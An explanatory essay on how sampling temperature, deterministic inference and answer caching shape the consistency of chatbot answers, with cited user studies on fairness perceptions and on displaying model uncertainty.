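Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Two people who ask it that question in separate chats will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes about 84–16, and their answers conflict about 26% of the time. At 0, the model always answers "yes", so their answers never conflict.

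| Temperature | Two answers conflict | One answer is right, if "yes" is correct | One answer is right, if "no" is correct | Both answers are wrong, if "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A lower temperature helps everyone if "yes" is correct, but if "no" is correct, a temperature of 0 makes the error permanent, and users can no longer discover it by asking again.

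The provider can't tell in advance which answer is correct, so it has to judge a temperature by its average results. If the more common answer is correct on 80% of questions like this one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises accuracy from 62% to 80%. That is a large gain for people who ask only once, as most do. But people who check by asking again lose a way to notice errors, because a second answer contradicts 55% of wrong first answers at a temperature of 1 and none at 0.

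This arithmetic applies to a model that gives its answer in its first word. When a model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most common answer. For example, a model might have a 40% chance of starting a line of reasoning that ends in "no", and a 30% chance of starting each of two others that end in "yes". It would answer "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always "no" at 0, because it would always start with the most probable line.

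### Who can still set the temperature

Users can't change the temperature on ChatGPT's and Gemini's web pages, and developers can't change it on some of the newest models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, the previous version, any temperature other than the default returns an error, according to LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models. The change goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service similar to LiteLLM, lists the removal of these settings as a major change in that model.

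OpenAI has also restricted developers' control of temperature. A developer who tried a temperature of 0.2 on GPT-5 got an error message that only the default of 1 was supported (quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, 2025). Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI systems, advises developers to set a temperature on GPT-5.1 and later models only when they have turned reasoning off. That option seems to be unavailable on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no way to turn reasoning off, and LiteLLM warns that OpenAI rejects requests to this model that set a temperature.

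Developers building on Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest model can no longer follow the usual advice to turn the temperature down. Google's Gemini 3 Flash still had an adjustable temperature when Dalla Pria and colleagues tested it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers can also set the temperature.

### Making answers repeatable

Even at a temperature of 0, answers can vary because the number of requests a server processes together affects how it rounds its sums. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that temperature and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

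Both birthplaces are correct, so the answers varied without contradicting each other. Rounding changes which word is chosen only when words are almost tied, so it would be very unlikely to change the first word on a 70–30 question. It could still redirect a long chain of reasoning if two words were almost tied at some point along the way.

The team solved this by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software that combines 1,000 values normally divides them into enough equal parts to keep the chip busy, perhaps four parts of 250. The team fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 values always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

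Making answers repeatable slowed the server. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput penalty of about 61.5%, but that figure is the increase in running time. Throughput, the number of answers per second, fell by 38%.

Other developers have taken up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. LLM-42, which *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* also covers, tries to avoid slowing down all traffic by limiting the extra work to requests that need a repeatable answer. For those requests, the server checks the text it generates and redoes any part that fails. More precise arithmetic also helps, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism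 in LLM Inference* (2025) cautions that it can't guarantee identical results.

The problem persisted in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described it as big enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it. The paper examines a different remedy, training the model further so that its top two choices are less often nearly tied.

Answers can be repeatable even at a high temperature. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes sampling repeatable, but the batch problem requires changes to the server.

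With both in place, a provider could keep the temperature at 1, give every request its own seed and record that seed. Users would still get varied answers, but engineers could regenerate any of them exactly. A saved copy of the answer would be enough for most complaints, but an exact rerun also lets engineers change one thing, such as a standing instruction, and see whether the answer changes.

### How caches match questions to answers

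A developer who can't set the temperature can still make answers consistent by storing them. An exact cache returns a stored answer only when a new request matches an old one character for character. The request usually includes the earlier conversation and the user's account instructions, so exact matches are rare in long chats. They are more common on a company's help page, where many people click the same suggested question.

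A similarity-based cache also catches rewordings. The software turns each question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares the list with those of earlier questions, and returns the stored answer if the closest match scores above a threshold. (Providers also offer prompt caching, which is different. It stores the calculations for text that the model has already read, and the model still generates a new answer.)

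Similarity-based caches can make false matches. "Can I deduct my home office if I'm employed?" and "Can I deduct my home office if I'm self-employed?" differ only by "self-" but can have opposite answers. A higher similarity threshold prevents more false matches but makes the cache less useful, because fewer questions match a stored answer. Similarity scores have the same weakness when used to measure whether answers are consistent.

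Stored answers can also go out of date. If a cache had kept ChatGPT's June 2024 answer that Paris and Tokyo had hosted the Olympics equally often, everyone who asked in September would have got a wrong answer, even if the model had access to newer information. Deleting stored answers after a set time reduces this problem, but a time limit that suits a question about the Olympics would be far too long for one about train delays.

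### Some users wrong, or all of them

Suppose 1,000 people ask the 70–30 question and "yes" is correct. Without a cache, about 300 of them get the wrong answer (usually between 270 and 330). If a cache stores the first answer the model generates, there is a 70% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 30% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of wrong answers is 300 either way.

But without a cache, two users who compare answers will find a contradiction 42% of the time. With a cache, both will get the same text, as will anyone who asks again. If the cache clears every night, a user could still find the contradiction by asking on another day.

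A cache makes the error easier for the provider to find and correct. Suppose one in 200 people who get a wrong answer report it. If the cache holds the wrong answer, the chance of at least one report is over 99%, and staff can see what everyone received and replace it for all future users. Without a cache, the chance of a report is about 78%, and a staff member who tries the question will probably see the right answer and may conclude nothing is wrong.

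It also matters whether the harm grows in proportion to the number of people misled. If 300 people turn up at a museum on the wrong day, each is inconvenienced about as much as if no one else had made the mistake. But if a stored answer sends all 1,000 people to the same evacuation route, the road may become blocked. The cache is then riskier, even though the expected number of errors is the same.

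If a provider generates five answers and stores the majority answer, the chance of storing "yes" rises from 70% to about 84%. This has almost the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, and it works on models whose temperature developers can't change. Generating five answers takes little extra compute per reader if 1,000 people will read the result. But if "no" is correct, the majority vote reduces the chance of storing the right answer from 30% to 16%.

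The five answers also show the provider how consistently the model answers, which a single stored answer would not. On a 70–30 question, the five include both answers 83% of the time. On a question where the model gives the same answer 98% of the time, all five match about 90% of the time. A provider could therefore store only unanimous answers and treat the rest as uncertain. This would not catch errors that the model makes every time, and the cache would then repeat them to everyone who asks.

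### What people consider fair

A cache gives everyone who asks the same question the same answer, but which answer it stores may depend partly on chance. Fairness researchers have studied a similar problem in automated decisions, which they call multiplicity. Several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, so whether someone gets a job interview may depend on which model the company happened to choose.

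Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 American adults for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Each participant read about an AI system that made one of eight decisions, such as whom to audit for tax, whether a scan showed a tumour or who should get an airline seat upgrade. Participants rated the system's fairness, learned that a second system agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and then rated the first system again.

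Their average overall rating of the decisions fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while their rating of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. These shifts are tiny and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, but the ratings suggest that people can doubt particular results without rejecting the system. However, participants had only read about the disagreement, and nobody had told them that their own case was affected.

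Participants had much stronger views about what should happen when the systems disagreed. Given two options at a time, they chose to let a human expert decide 79.5% of the time when that was an option, but chose a random decision only 27.9% of the time when it was offered. Sticking with the original system was also unpopular, although people usually preferred it to a random decision.

Using one system for everyone resembles caching, while a random decision resembles sampling. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically the same for a person who encounters the system once, because either way the outcome is unknown and somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that people may have imagined dealing with the system repeatedly, or assumed that a fixed system would be more predictable and accountable.

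Philosophers have defended random choice as a way to avoid repeating the same mistake everywhere. If every employer uses the same screening software, an applicant it wrongly rejects can't get an interview anywhere, whereas employers with different methods would make different mistakes. Caching raises the same concern, because if a benefits office's chatbot stores a wrong answer about who is eligible, it may discourage every eligible person who asks.

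The survey is only indirect evidence about chatbots, though, because a user can ignore or check a chatbot's answer, which an applicant can't do with a rejection. Participants also judged disagreements between two systems, not one system that changed its answer. Their tolerance of chance varied by task. When they could suggest their own solutions, many proposed a random choice for seat upgrades, while more than 80% mentioned a human expert for tumour detection.

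A provider that can't have staff review every question could send them only those that get contradictory answers. In the earlier 10,000-question example, a system that asked each question twice behind the scenes would pass about 13% of the questions to staff, and only errors that appeared in both answers would reach users. Meyer and colleagues similarly suggest using better models to reduce the number of disagreements and leaving experts to settle the rest.

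### Four ways to show an unstable answer

When no expert is available, the provider has to decide how much of the variation in the model's answers to show users. The table uses two hypothetical questions. The model gives the same answer 70% of the time on the first and makes the same mistake every time on the second.

| Display | 70–30 question | Question with a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | One confident answer, with no sign of the split | One confident wrong answer |
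| Two answers | A contradiction 42% of the time, two matching answers 58% | Two matching wrong answers |
| Agreement score from ten answers | About "7 out of 10 agreed" | "10 out of 10 agreed" |
| Worded uncertainty | "I am somewhat sure that…" | Probably "I am sure that…" |

When a model splits 70–30 between two answers, two responses will match more often than they differ, which hides the split. This is another reason to doubt the advice to show two responses when a model is less than 90% accurate. If the software generated ten responses without showing them, they would all match only about 3% of the time. A score for how well those ten agree would therefore give users more information with less reading. However, the software must be able to tell which responses mean the same thing, which is easy for yes-or-no answers and much harder for five paragraphs of advice.

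Expressing uncertainty in words can convey similar information in a single answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 Americans and older models, including GPT-3.5. Each participant read a model's explanations for its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

The team compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, which is roughly how often it would choose that option if resampled at a temperature of 1. When the team compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing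 would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose with the certainty expressed. Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation from existing ratings, because no participants used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

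Participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Worded uncertainty helped them recognize when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to answer more accurately than it did. They couldn't look anything up, so the study may underestimate how useful the wording would be to someone who can. Contradictions had the same limitation in the experiments with Lee and colleagues' Nobel question and with Theta.

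A 2026 experiment did let people check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with two possible answers each. GPT-4o mini had answered half of them correctly. Participants could open links or search the web, and saw one of four displays:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with one uncertainty score for the whole text.
- A diagram of the argument with a score for each step.
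- The text with uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no significant change | 4.09 | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no significant change | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and two had effects a designer would probably not want. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to open links or search the web, perhaps because the diagram itself felt like a check. The single score made people slightly less sure of their own answers without significantly changing what they chose or how often they checked.

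Uncertainty displays may still work despite these results. The single score and the step scores came from the model's own reports of its uncertainty, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The three displays also differed in how the team calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain their different results. None used a score based on agreement between resampled answers, so we don't know whether showing "7 out of 10 agreed" would lead more people to check.

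A display may help more if it shows people where to look. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied Grok) tested a system of the same name that highlights doubtful details in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people reviewed one text with U-Lens and another with labels that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could check only five statements in each text before handing it to an imaginary teammate.

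With U-Lens, participants finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was too small for the study to confirm. The texts came from a small model, and the researchers had chosen ones with a fair number of errors, so there were plenty to highlight.

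But highlighting may lead people to trust whatever the system leaves unmarked. One participant said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another felt they had to search the unmarked text for problems the system had missed, which added to their work. The highlighting is most likely to miss errors that a model makes with confidence.

### When consistency helps and when variation does

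Consistency is most valuable where an official answer exists. A customer who asks how long they have to return a jacket needs the same answer every time, and so does the employee who serves them. The provider can have someone verify the answer before storing it, so the quality of the model's first answer doesn't matter. Returning the stored answer to a different question, or after the policy has changed, is then a greater danger than random variation from sampling.

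Equal treatment is a good reason to prefer consistency, but a temperature of 0 gives the same answer only to people who send exactly the same text. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, telling the same quarrel from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Two applicants in identical circumstances may still get different advice because they describe those circumstances differently, which is no fairer than getting different advice by chance. For eligibility rules, a checked list of conditions would treat people more equally than a chatbot with repeatable answers.

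Auditors also need repeatable answers, because they can't tell whether a repair worked if the output changes on its own. But one repeatable answer per question doesn't show how close the model was to answering differently. To find that out, auditors have to sample many answers at the temperature users get. They can do this without showing users the variation.

Users benefit from seeing variation when an error could cause serious harm and they can check the answer. If a model gives different answers about whether two medicines are safe together, showing the disagreement and directing the user to a pharmacist is better than showing either answer alone. It also doesn't rely on the user pressing "Try again", which they may do only after an unwelcome answer. Good sources may be even more useful, since they helped people in Theta's experiments tell right answers from wrong ones. If the user can't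 consult anyone or look anything up, a warning may only make them less confident in a choice they have to make anyway.

On moral and political questions, disagreement between answers may reflect a real dispute. A percentage could mislead people here, because "7 out of 10 agreed" measures how often the model takes a side, not how strong that side's case is. A single answer with the main arguments for both sides would give each user what is now split across separate chats. That answer could be cached for everyone without hiding the disagreement.

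There is little reason to suppress variation in creative work. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic output in general, arguing that variability is central to how these models work. That seems right for brainstorming and wedding toasts, where a cache would give every guest's speech the same joke. The argument is weaker for a dosage or a filing deadline, where a user needs one correct answer and gains nothing from a wrong alternative unless it prompts them to check.
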